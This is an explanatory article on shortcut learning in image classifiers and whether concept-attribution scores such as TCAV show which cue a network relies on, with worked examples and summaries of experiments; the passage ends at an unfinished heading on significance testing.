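# Do concept-attribution scores show which cue a neural network relies on?

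## Cues, noise and what it means to rely on a cue

Suppose a neural network that classifies pictures correctly labels a photograph "cab" when the photograph shows a cab with the word "cab" printed beneath it. The network could have used the vehicle, the word or both, and the label alone does not show which. We can find out by giving the same network a photograph of a cab with no caption, or one with the word "zebra" beneath it.

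Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures like this one to test TCAV, the best-known concept-attribution method. TCAV scores how much a network uses a human-named concept. People use such scores to check whether a classifier has learned its task or only something correlated with it. To check the scores themselves, we need to define "uses" independently of them, which requires a few other definitions.

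A classifier takes an input, such as a picture, and returns one class from a fixed list. A neural network does this in stages called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers it produces for a given picture are its activations. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which is the network's score for that class before conversion to a probability. The network returns the class with the highest logit.

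A cue is any property of the input that helps predict the label, such as the outline of the vehicle, its yellow paint or the printed word. A concept is a property that people can name and illustrate with examples, such as "striped" or "has a caption". A faint pixel pattern that nobody has a word for can be a cue without being a concept. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The caption is therefore a shortcut when the task is to recognise vehicles, and the vehicle is one when the task is to read signs.

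When every training picture of a cab contains the word "cab", and pictures of other vehicles likewise contain their class names, a network can classify them all correctly from either the word or the vehicle. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call such data diagonal in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A network that reads the words and one that recognises the vehicles get the same training accuracy on diagonal data, so other evidence is needed to tell which cue a network relies on.

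### Encoded and relied on

One place to look is inside the network. A researcher freezes the network, collects the activations of one layer for pictures with and without a caption, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the layer encodes the caption. Encoded means no more than that: the property is recoverable from the activations, whether or not the output depends on it. Reliance is the degree to which the output does depend on a cue, as shown by changing or removing that cue. (Usage varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) keeps "encoded" for information that the model uses and calls the rest "decodable".)

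A toy layer shows why the first does not imply the second. Let the activation *a*₁ be 1 when the picture contains a cab and 0 otherwise, let *a*₂ be 1 when the caption reads "cab" and 0 otherwise, and let the cab logit be 3*a*₁ + 0*a*₂. A probe can tell from *a*₂ without error whether the caption reads "cab", but changing the caption never changes the logit. The probe is trained only on the activations, and what the output depends on is determined by the weights that come after them.

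Real networks also carry information about cues they don't rely on. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) ran pictures of coloured, textured shapes through untrained versions of two common image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Linear probes recovered the colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The networks had random weights and had not learned to rely on anything, so the probes were picking up colour information carried through from the pixels.

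Training does not remove information that is useless for the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained text networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and they did about as well on networks trained on the same amount of mixed-tense text. Much of this information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers started networks with random vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

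A network can also encode a cue clearly but rely on it little when classifying. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. Probes recovered the shape with 77.9% accuracy from AlexNet and 66.2% from ResNet-50, against a chance level of 6.25%. When the networks named either the correct shape or the correct texture, AlexNet chose the shape in only 37.5% of cases and ResNet-50 in 28.4%. The networks therefore relied on shape to some extent, but one could not have inferred how little from the probes' accuracy.

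Changing the activations gives more direct evidence. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), Elazar and colleagues found that erasing a property from the activations often leaves the predictions unchanged. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a finer version of this test, which first splits the activations into many separate features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output far more often than deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that correlates with the property instead of the property itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Similarly, a caption probe might have learned to detect a white strip at the bottom of the picture.

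Low probe accuracy doesn't prove that a network ignores something, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers, a newer type of image network, that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count at the objects' positions, but overwriting the activations there changed the answers. In the final layer, probes read the count well, but overwriting the activations at the same positions had no effect.

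### Three tests of reliance

Measuring reliance therefore means changing the input and recording what happens to the output. Three methods are common. A removal test measures the network's accuracy on inputs with one cue removed. A conflict test records which class the network chooses when two cues point to different classes. A counterfactual test measures the difference between the network's outputs for a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that differ only in one concept.

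These can give quite different readings of the same network. Suppose a network with three classes (cab, zebra, cucumber) adds 3 to the logit of the object's class and 10 to the logit of the class the caption names.

| Object | Caption | Cab logit | Zebra logit | Cucumber logit | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cab | "cab" | 13 | 0 | 0 | cab |
| cab | none | 3 | 0 | 0 | cab |
| cab | "zebra" | 3 | 10 | 0 | zebra |
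| none | "cab" | 10 | 0 | 0 | cab |

The network scores 100% without captions, so a tester who ran only this test would report that it does not rely on captions at all. It scores 0% when the captions name the wrong class, and a tester who ran only that test would report that it relies only on captions. The network also scores 100% when the object is removed and the caption is kept, so the two removal tests together make it look as if the network needs neither cue.

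All of these measurements are correct, since each cue is sufficient when the other is missing and the network follows the caption when the two conflict. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for real networks. A conflict test shows which cue dominates when cues disagree, while a removal test shows what the network loses without a cue, so the two results need not contradict each other.

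Accuracy also doesn't measure how much each cue contributes. A network that added 3 for the object and 3.1 for the caption would get the same 100% and 0%, while one that added 3 and 2.9 would score 100% on the conflict test. Counterfactual pairs recover the contributions in this example if the tester compares logits. Deleting the caption from a correctly captioned cab lowers the cab logit from 13 to 3, and deleting the cab lowers it from 13 to 10, so the differences match the 10 added for the caption and the 3 added for the object. Comparing probabilities hides most of the object's contribution. Deleting the caption lowers the probability of "cab" from nearly 100% to 91%, but deleting the cab lowers it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, because the caption alone makes the network almost certain.

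Each test depends on assumptions about the edited inputs. A removal test works only if the edit removes the cue and little else. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, smoothed away the texture of photographs and found that a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shape, it kept 28%. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, contrary to the usual interpretation of the conflict tests.

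Jiang and colleagues object that shuffling may destroy more of what makes a category recognisable. They built an index of that damage from hand-designed image features and compared blurring with warping at equal damage. All five convolutional networks they tested (the family that includes ResNet-50) then lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that the networks rely on texture. The matching may not fully explain this reversal, though, because Jiang and colleagues also warped the pictures where the earlier study had shuffled pieces. At one ordinary setting, before any matching, the five networks already kept less accuracy under blur (68% on average) than under warping (72%). The answer to which cue a network relies on therefore depends on the edit as well as the network.

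A conflict test assumes that both cues are recognisable, separable and about equally strong in the picture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found all three assumptions doubtful for the standard set of shape-against-texture pictures. When convolutional networks could answer with any class they knew, they named the shape's class for 4% of the pictures, the texture's class for 21%, and neither for roughly three quarters. The usual summary score divides shape answers by the total of shape and texture answers, so it ignores the pictures for which the network named neither. A network that names the shape for 8% of pictures and the texture for 2% therefore scores 0.8, the same as one that names them for 80% and 20%.

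The two cues are not equally strong in these pictures, because the texture covers the whole image and the shape covers only part of it. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment that whitened the background and then gradually restored the texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose as the texture returned. A large caption over a small cab would similarly bias a caption test toward the caption.

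Counterfactual pairs need the cleanest edits. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned to use monitors to recognize keyboards. Erasing the monitor from a desk photograph lowers the score for "keyboard", while erasing the keyboard leaves it fairly high. Making such a pair requires an outline of the object and a program that fills the hole plausibly, and any trace the program leaves is a second difference between the two pictures. Each pair is also evidence about only one input. If a network uses the caption only when the object is hard to make out, pairs made from clear photographs will show no reliance on the caption.

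All three tests may also use edited images that are unlike any the network saw in training. If every training picture had a caption, training did not determine how the network responds to an empty strip. If accuracy then drops to 60% on pictures without captions, the network may have needed the word, or the blank strip may have disrupted it in some way unrelated to reading. Burgert and colleagues concede that their own edits have the same problem, since shuffling pieces of an image leaves block edges that may affect a network independently of shape.

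### Caption noise and label noise

Experimenters can pull two cues apart during training by making one of them unreliable. Caption noise is the share of training images in which another word has replaced the correct caption. Say there are three equally common classes, and 30% of the captions are words such as "rabbit" that name no class. A classifier that uses only the caption is right on the 70% with correct captions. On the rest it has to guess, and it guesses right a third of the time, which adds 10 points:

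0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.8

With caption noise *p* and *K* equally common classes, a classifier that uses only the caption scores (1 − *p*) + *p*/*K*, while one that uses only the object still scores 100%. With three classes, 30% caption noise therefore creates a 20-point gap between two cues that were equally accurate without noise. At 100% noise, the caption-only classifier scores no better than chance.

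Accuracy depends on which words replace the correct captions. If the replacements name other classes, a caption-only classifier cannot detect which captions are wrong, and it scores 70%. The network that adds 3 for the object and 10 for the caption would also score 70% on that data, because some captions now name a different class from the object. If the replacement is "rabbit", this network scores 100% at every noise level, so giving the caption more weight never lowers its training accuracy. Neutral words are more useful for testing, though, because a network trained with some of them has already processed captions that carry no information. A tester can then remove the cue by printing "rabbit" instead of leaving an unfamiliar blank.

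Label noise is the share of training examples with a wrong label, such as a cab labeled "zebra". It makes every cue match the labels less often. At 30% label noise and no caption noise, the object and the caption each match the label in 70% of the examples, so label noise alone favors neither cue. Adding 30% caption noise, independent of the label errors, leaves the object's match rate at 70% and lowers the caption-only classifier's accuracy to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 59%. The gap between the cues is then 11 points, compared with 20 points for the same caption noise and clean labels.

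This arithmetic assumes that a correct caption names what is in the picture. If a script prints the captions from the label file, including its mistakes, the caption agrees with every label while the object agrees with 70% of them, so label noise makes the caption a better predictor of the label than the object is.

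## Experiments on which cue a network learns

We can calculate from the noise in each cue which one predicts the label better, but not which one a network will learn. Even when several cues match every label, networks rely on some more than others, usually the same ones across training runs.

### Cues that predict equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on diagonal data, in which each cue alone is enough to identify the class. With three classes and the cues colour and shape, for example, every red object in the training set is a square, every green one an ellipse and every blue one a triangle. The test pictures cover all nine combinations, including those in which the cues disagree, such as red triangles and blue squares. The researchers scored the network's answers twice, once against colour labels and once against shape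 labels.

A network that uses only colour scores 100% against the colour labels. It scores 33.3% against the shape labels, because the two sets of labels agree on three of the nine combinations. No network can score 100% against both, since it would have to give the same red triangle two different labels. The procedure is a conflict test that includes a few pictures on which the labels agree, and it works for any number of cues.

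The experiment used two image datasets, dSprites and UTKFace. dSprites contains 737,280 pictures of simple shapes on a black background, in every combination of shape, size, orientation and position. Scimeca and colleagues added four colours, which made 2.9 million pictures, and used colour, scale, shape and orientation as the cues, with three classes each. They also merged orientations that look identical, such as a square before and after a 90-degree turn. UTKFace contains 33,488 photographs of faces annotated with age, gender and ethnicity. Its gender annotation has only two values, so the researchers reduced the other two cues to two classes.

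The researchers trained three kinds of network: a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer ResNet and a small vision transformer. They trained each kind ten times from different random starting weights. On dSprites, all three relied mostly on colour, with scores near 100% against the colour labels. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33% on every other cue, the score expected if they used colour alone. The ResNet also relied somewhat on scale, less on shape and least on orientation. When the researchers left colour out of the set of agreeing cues, scale became the dominant cue and the rest kept their order.

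On the faces, all three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. No cue dominated as colour had, and the fully connected network varied more between runs, but the order was the same. Without ethnicity as a cue, the networks relied most on gender. Scimeca and colleagues noticed that none of the three cues accounted for the networks' 100% accuracy on faces where all the cues agreed, and suspected that the networks also used a cue nobody had annotated. That is possible, but a mixture of the annotated cues could produce a similar pattern. A network that took a majority vote among three two-class cues would score 100% when they agreed and only 75% against each cue's own labels.

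### Why colour wins

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues looked at the space of possible networks, where each point is a network and each dimension is one of its weights. Many of these networks classify the diagonal training set correctly. Some of those use colour and others use orientation, and the two groups cannot overlap. If the colour networks fill much more of the space, training is more likely to end at one of them.

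Ordinary training on diagonal data rarely produces an orientation network, so the researchers made one by training on all the combinations with orientation labels. They then shifted its weights by a random amount, trained it for another 50 epochs (passes through the data) and checked which cue it used. They did the same for each of the other cues. Colour networks went back to using colour even after large shifts. Shape, scale and orientation networks turned into colour networks as the shifts grew, and orientation networks did so at the smallest shifts.

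The researchers also connected pairs of networks by paths along which every intermediate network still classified the diagonal data correctly. On the path from a colour network to an orientation network, the networks used colour until close to the orientation end. The switch between cues was usually abrupt, so most networks along these paths relied heavily on one cue rather than an even mixture.

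These measurements do not fully match the order of preference. Shape networks tolerated larger shifts than scale networks, although the ResNet had preferred scale to shape. On the faces, the retrained networks did not settle on a clear cue within 50 epochs. The training loss also rose more steeply around gender networks than around age networks, although under the theory it should be flatter around networks that use the preferred cue.

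The researchers propose that colour takes up a larger share of the space because it is simpler. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, measures simplicity precisely but cannot be computed. They instead counted the parameters in the smallest version of the ResNet that could learn a cue's labels with less than 1% training error. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. None of the versions they tried, which had up to 273,000 parameters, could learn orientation. The ResNet preferred the cues in the same order, with colour first and orientation last.

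Earlier theory connects simplicity with abundance. If one picks a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function *f* is at most about

2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

where *K*(*f*) is the complexity of the function, *a* is a positive constant and *b* is another constant. Complex functions are therefore rare. Training does not pick weights at random, though, so the argument also needs gradient descent (the usual training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss) to find solutions roughly in proportion to how common they are. The experiments with shifted weights support this, but the comparison with complexity rests on four cues and one family of networks. It seems safer to take the order of the cues as a finding and the explanation from random weights as a plausible account of it.

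### Making the preferred cue less reliable

If a network relies on a cue because it is easy to learn, making that cue wrong some of the time might push the network to learn the other one. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) tested this in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*. They made black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels, in three classes, with two cues. One was a scatter of 27 pixels, spread evenly for one class, gathered in the centre for another and in the corner for the third. The other was a code of three small symbols, such as two crosses and a plus sign, placed at random and also totalling 27 pixels. A fully connected network needed about 95 epochs to learn the scatter pattern alone and 849 to learn the symbols alone.

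They then trained networks on both cues together, first with every pattern correct and then with patterns from the wrong class in 23% of the images. The symbols always matched the label. With one hidden layer of 100 units, the test accuracies were:

| Training images | Both cues | Symbols only | Patterns only | Both cues, 23% false patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbols only | 67.9% | 100% | 38.7% | 68.0% |
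| Patterns only | 79.2% | 33.5% | 99.3% | 64.3% |
| Both cues | 97.5% | 33.3% | 96.2% | 75.6% |
| Both cues, 23% false patterns | 96.3% | 85.0% | 77.4% | 87.1% |

When both cues were reliable, the network did no better than chance on symbols alone, but after training with false patterns it scored 85.0%. Scores for networks with 10 and 500 hidden units rose to 73.3% and 86.5%, respectively.

This is the closest published analogue of caption noise, with the scatter pattern acting as the caption. The false patterns belonged to other classes, so they correspond to captions that name the wrong object, not to neutral words such as "rabbit". On the noisy images, a network that used only the patterns would score about 77%, and one that used only the symbols would score 100%. The network trained on noisy images scored 87.1%, so the noise had made it start using the symbols, but it still used the patterns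 as well.

The two cues were not fully separate. The accuracy of the network trained on symbols alone fell from 100% to 67.9% when patterns appeared beside them, so the extra pixels interfered with recognizing the symbols. Images with symbols alone also contain 27 evenly spread pixels, much like the pattern of one class. A network that prioritized the patterns might therefore assign all these images to that class and score 33%, even if it had learned something about the symbols. The study tested only one noise level, so it does not show how reliance changes as noise increases.

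A network can keep relying on its preferred cue when that cue contains a smaller amount of noise. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A simple feature needs one piece, while a complex feature needs several because the two classes alternate in bands. They gave fully connected networks one simple feature and many complex ones. The complex features were perfectly predictive, but the simple feature carried no information in 10% of the examples, so a classifier using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy.

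The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data. Shuffling the simple feature among the examples reduced their accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. An extensive search over training settings did not change this. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100%, so they were able to learn the complex ones. When the simple feature was present, training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, above the 95% that this feature allows, which suggests that the networks memorised many of the examples where it was uninformative. A network that can memorise these examples gets little benefit during training from learning a better cue.

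Shah and colleagues found that larger image networks also relied on only one cue. They placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, with zeros above cars and ones above trucks. Four standard convolutional networks trained on these images relied only on the digit. Swapping the photographs between images did not change the distribution of the networks' logits, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

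It is unclear why noise changed the cue in the 2019 experiment and not in this one. The false patterns affected 23% of the images and pointed to a wrong class, while the simple feature was merely uninformative in 10% of the examples. The cues and stopping rules also differed. Neither study varied the noise while holding these other things fixed.

### Predictivity and availability

One can think of the result as a trade-off between how reliable a cue is and how easy it is to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these predictivity and availability. They built inputs of 100 numbers from two hidden cues, each with its own direction in the input. Predictivity was the probability that the cue's sign matched the class. To make one cue more available, they scaled up its contribution to the input, similar to enlarging an object or raising its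 contrast.

Each cue is imperfect, so the best possible classifier would use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much that classifier would rely on the shortcut, and counted only the network's reliance beyond that amount as bias. When both cues had a predictivity of 90%, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available than the main cue, they preferred it even if it was less predictive. In one set of experiments, where the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% against the main cue's 90% but a scale 64 times as large, deeper networks showed more bias towards the shortcut.

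Networks without a nonlinear step between layers showed relatively little bias, while adding one hidden layer with such a step was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues derived this difference mathematically for very wide two-layer networks. Let *a* be a cue's availability and *μ* the distance of each class's average from the dividing line, measured in standard deviations. A cue's predictivity increases with *μ*. According to the derivation, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

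*a*(shortcut) × *μ*(shortcut) > *a*(main) × *μ*(main)

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a *μ* of 1.28 and one of 85% to a *μ* of 1.04. The derivation therefore predicts that a network will rely more on the less predictive shortcut once it is about 1.24 times as available as the other. Because the derivation uses approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, not its size, one should not expect this threshold in a real network. It does show why the amount of caption noise needed to make a network change cues would differ between networks, depending on how much easier the caption is to use than the object.

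The same pattern appeared in images. The researchers trained ResNet-18s on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where each object's colour was a cue. The networks were biased towards the larger object even when its colour was the less predictive cue. For more natural pictures, the researchers used Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much more than it would for the best possible classifier. Making the birds larger, removing patches of the background and taking out its colour each raised accuracy on those pictures.

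Newer work mostly supports this picture but makes the two quantities harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so adding noise to a cue would also lower its measured availability. When several shortcuts are present, the measure can miss one that the network learns later than the others. In Waterbirds, for example, the imbalance between classes acted as another shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyzes regression mathematically and relates the strength of a learned shortcut to both its simplicity and its correlation with the proper cue. It also proves that relying on a shortcut can improve accuracy on data like the training data, which may help explain why ordinary validation does not discourage it.

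Which cue a network learns still depends on how it is trained. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) cites two studies in which ordinary training, with enough tuning, was surprisingly robust to shortcuts. Networks have a strong tendency to learn easy cues, but knowing which cues are simplest is not enough to determine which ones a network relies on.

### What happens to the other cue

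One reason a cue learned early can slow the learning of another is that gradients shrink as the network's predictions improve. Networks usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability *p*. The gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is *p* − 1, so its size is 0.5 when *p* is 50% and 0.01 when *p* is 99%. Once the network gives "cab" a probability of 99% from the caption alone, pictures of cabs produce only a weak signal for learning what a cab looks like.

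In 2018, *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a version of this effect in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general account. For a simplified network with two coupled features, it proves that strengthening the dominant feature lowers the trained network's response to the other one. It also gives an example with two-dimensional points, in which a network with 500 hidden units learned to use both coordinates. When a slight shift of the points let a straight line separate the classes, the network learned to use only the horizontal position.

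This mechanism suggests how cue noise could help. A false caption gives the wrong answer, so the loss on that picture stays high and the network keeps receiving a strong training signal. The network can reduce the loss by learning the object or by memorising the picture. The experiments with false patterns and with the noisy simple feature are consistent with both outcomes, though neither study measured the gradients.

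A network's activations may still clearly encode a cue that its predictions don't rely on. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit on top matched the label in every training picture, their ResNet-20 scored 0% on the worst group of pictures in which the two halves disagreed. They then trained a probe on the activations of the last convolutional layer. The probe recovered the harder cue, in the lower half, well when that half showed other digits or items of clothing, but not when it showed photographs of cars and trucks. When the top digit matched only 99% or 95% of the labels, the probe recovered the harder cue well in all three cases.

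Removing the digit was a less conclusive test. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a black upper half looks more like a one than a zero, since a one has fewer white pixels. A network could therefore still rely on the upper half after the digit was removed.

The contrast is larger in Waterbirds, where about 5% of the training birds have the wrong kind of background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reported accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background. The network scored 73.8% on the composite pictures and 93.7% when the birds stood on plain grey. When the researchers removed every mismatched picture from training, accuracy on the worst group fell to 38.4%, but it was still 94% on grey backgrounds. The networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight when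 both were present. The researchers also found that the logits were close to the sum of separate contributions from the bird and the background, as in the network that added 3 for the object and 10 for the caption.

If the activations already contain the bird information, one can change which cue the network relies on without teaching it anything new about birds. The researchers replaced the last layer, kept all earlier layers fixed, and trained the new layer on a small set in which birds and backgrounds were balanced. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted as in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, the worst group's accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

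These results show that much of the reliance, but not all of it, is in the last layer's weights. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with altered textures raised the share of shape answers from 21.4% to 34.0% in a test where shape and texture conflict. Training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it could help the worst group but left the classifier susceptible to shortcuts. *Complexity Matters* (2024) is consistent with both findings. It reports that an easier shortcut slows the learning of the proper cue, and that the network retains the shortcut afterwards. The two cues occupy separate parts of the network, and retraining the last layer reduces that layer's reliance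 on the part that carries the shortcut.

### Label noise

There is little direct evidence on label noise, and the experiments differ in how they corrupt the labels. In some of them, the shortcut matches the label even when the label is wrong, as captions printed from the label file would.

In Coloured MNIST, for example, the task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network that identified every digit correctly would score 75%. The digits are red or green, and the colour matches the noisy label in 90% of one training set and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. In *Gradient Starvation*, an ordinary network scored 91.1% on the training pictures and 23.7% on the test. A network trained on grey pictures scored 73.0%, so the digits were learnable despite the noise.

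Colour was both easy to learn and more predictive than the digit, and this experiment cannot separate their effects. It also had no matching run with clean labels, so it does not show how much of the reliance on colour came from the label noise. When the researchers penalised large logits, which reduces starvation, test accuracy rose to 68.4%. On blank coloured pictures, this network still followed the misleading colour and scored only 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. It was less confident in those answers, so the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present. This is another example of a network that has learned a cue but relies on it less heavily than the ordinary network does. The researchers chose their training settings using the test data, and they warn against taking the 68.4% as a fair estimate of performance elsewhere.

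*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test, using text classifiers. The experiment raised the share of wrong labels in steps without changing how well the shortcut predicted the label. Ordinary classifiers shifted their reliance to the shortcut, and their accuracy collapsed when the test data reversed the shortcut's relation to the label. Classifiers trained by invariant risk minimisation were largely insensitive to the noise. That method uses several training sets in which the shortcut's reliability differs, and favours cues whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Predictivity alone would produce much of the shift in ordinary classifiers, because the noise made only the proper cue less predictive.

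Label noise might favour a shortcut even if it makes both cues less accurate, because it narrows the accuracy gap between them. For example, 30% label noise cut the caption's disadvantage from 20 points to 11. Noise also gives a network that uses the proper cue many exceptions to memorise, whereas it had none with clean labels. A small difference in how easy the cues are to learn could then determine which one the network uses.

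*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) makes a related argument about networks that can memorise all their training data. In its simulations, the shortcut solution needed larger weights than the alternative when labels were clean. As label noise increased, the shortcut tended to need smaller weights, and the trained classifier relied on it more. Label noise also raised the error on minority groups much more than on the majority. More data reduced the errors for both, even with the noise, so the amount of data probably matters as well as the noise rate.

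Some papers use "noise" in a cue to mean that its appearance varies from picture to picture, like a word in different typefaces. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) analyses such cues in a two-layer network. It proves that the output early in training depends almost entirely on the shortcut if the shortcut varies much less, relative to its strength, than the proper cue does. This can happen even when the proper cue predicts the class better. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), likewise concludes that models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier. Neither result covers corrupted labels.

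### Written text against image content

The question of the cab and its caption arises outside the laboratory in networks that process both pictures and language. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text from the internet. When they put a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Much of the apple was still visible, so a person would have recognised it easily.

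This conflict test shows that the word can override the object, but not why. Nobody had controlled how often written words matched the contents of CLIP's training pictures, so CLIP may have followed the word because it was a reliable cue, an easy one to use, or both. CLIP does not always follow the larger object, which limits how far the result about large and small coloured shapes generalizes.

A network can also ignore the image when the text is a separate input. Scimeca and colleagues cite earlier work on networks that answer questions about images, which often ignore the image altogether. A question such as "what color is the banana in the image?" can usually be answered correctly without the image, so the question's wording is the shortcut. A test would need a picture of a green banana to reveal this, because a network using the shortcut would still answer correctly for yellow bananas.

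## How concept scores are computed

Removal, conflict and counterfactual tests all require changing a cue in the input, which is often hard to do without altering something else. Concept-attribution methods make the change inside the network instead. They estimate the direction in which a layer's activations shift when a concept is present, then calculate how the output responds to a shift in that direction. One such method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), needs only example pictures and access to the trained network.

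### From example pictures to a TCAV score

The analyst picks a concept, a class *k* and a layer. The layer splits the network into two functions: *f* turns a picture *x* into the layer's activations, and *h* turns those activations into the logit for class *k*. The procedure of Kim and colleagues then has six steps:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, and a set of random pictures. They need not come from the training data, and for some concepts 30 pictures from an image search engine were enough.
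2. Run both sets through the network and record the layer's activations. A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, which the analyst flattens into one long list of numbers.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from these activations. Its boundary is a line if the layer has two activations, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane if it has more.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the boundary (its normal), pointing to the concept's side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV, written *v*.
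5. For each picture of class *k*, compute the gradient of the class's logit, which lists how fast the logit changes as each activation changes. The dot product of the gradient and the CAV is the picture's concept sensitivity, *S*(*x*).
6. Count the share of the pictures whose concept sensitivity is positive. This is the TCAV score.

As formulas, the concept sensitivity is

*S*(*x*) = lim(ε→0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

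and the TCAV score is

TCAV = (number of class-*k* inputs with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of class-*k* inputs)

The linear classifier is a probe, and the gradient adds the information that a probe lacks about the weights after the layer.

Take a layer with two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, the class "cab" and the concept "has a caption". Suppose the activations of captioned pictures cluster around (4, 4) and those of random pictures around (1, 0), and that both clusters are round and equally spread. The best boundary is then perpendicular to the line between the two centres, so the CAV points along that line. The centres differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Let the cab logit be 4*a*₁ − *a*₂². Its gradient is (4, −2*a*₂), and four pictures of cabs might give:

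| Picture | Activations | Gradient | Concept sensitivity | Positive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 2.4 | yes |
| B | (3, 0.5) | (4, −1) | 1.6 | yes |
| C | (1, 1) | (4, −2) | 0.8 | yes |
| D | (4, 2) | (4, −4) | −0.8 | no |

The TCAV score is 0.75, which means that for three quarters of the cab pictures, a vanishingly small step along the CAV at this layer would raise the cab logit. The score does not depend on the size of the rise, because Kim and colleagues wanted the number to be easy to read. Analysts usually take a score near 1 to mean that the concept pushes the network towards the class, and a score near 0 to mean that it pushes the network away. A score near 0.5 means no consistent effect, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025).

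The score varied between pictures only because the logit was not linear in the activations. The logit is usually linear in the activations of the last layer before it, so the gradient there is the same for every picture and the TCAV score is either 0 or 1. A sensitivity of exactly zero counts as "not positive", so in the toy layer whose cab logit was 3*a*₁ + 0*a*₂, the caption direction (0, 1) gets a score of 0, the same as a concept that lowers the logit in every picture.

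Kim and colleagues also suggest sorting new pictures by how closely their activations align with a CAV, to check what it has picked up. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties. Sorting pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO" put pinstripes at the top, perhaps because of the suits in the example pictures.

### The significance test

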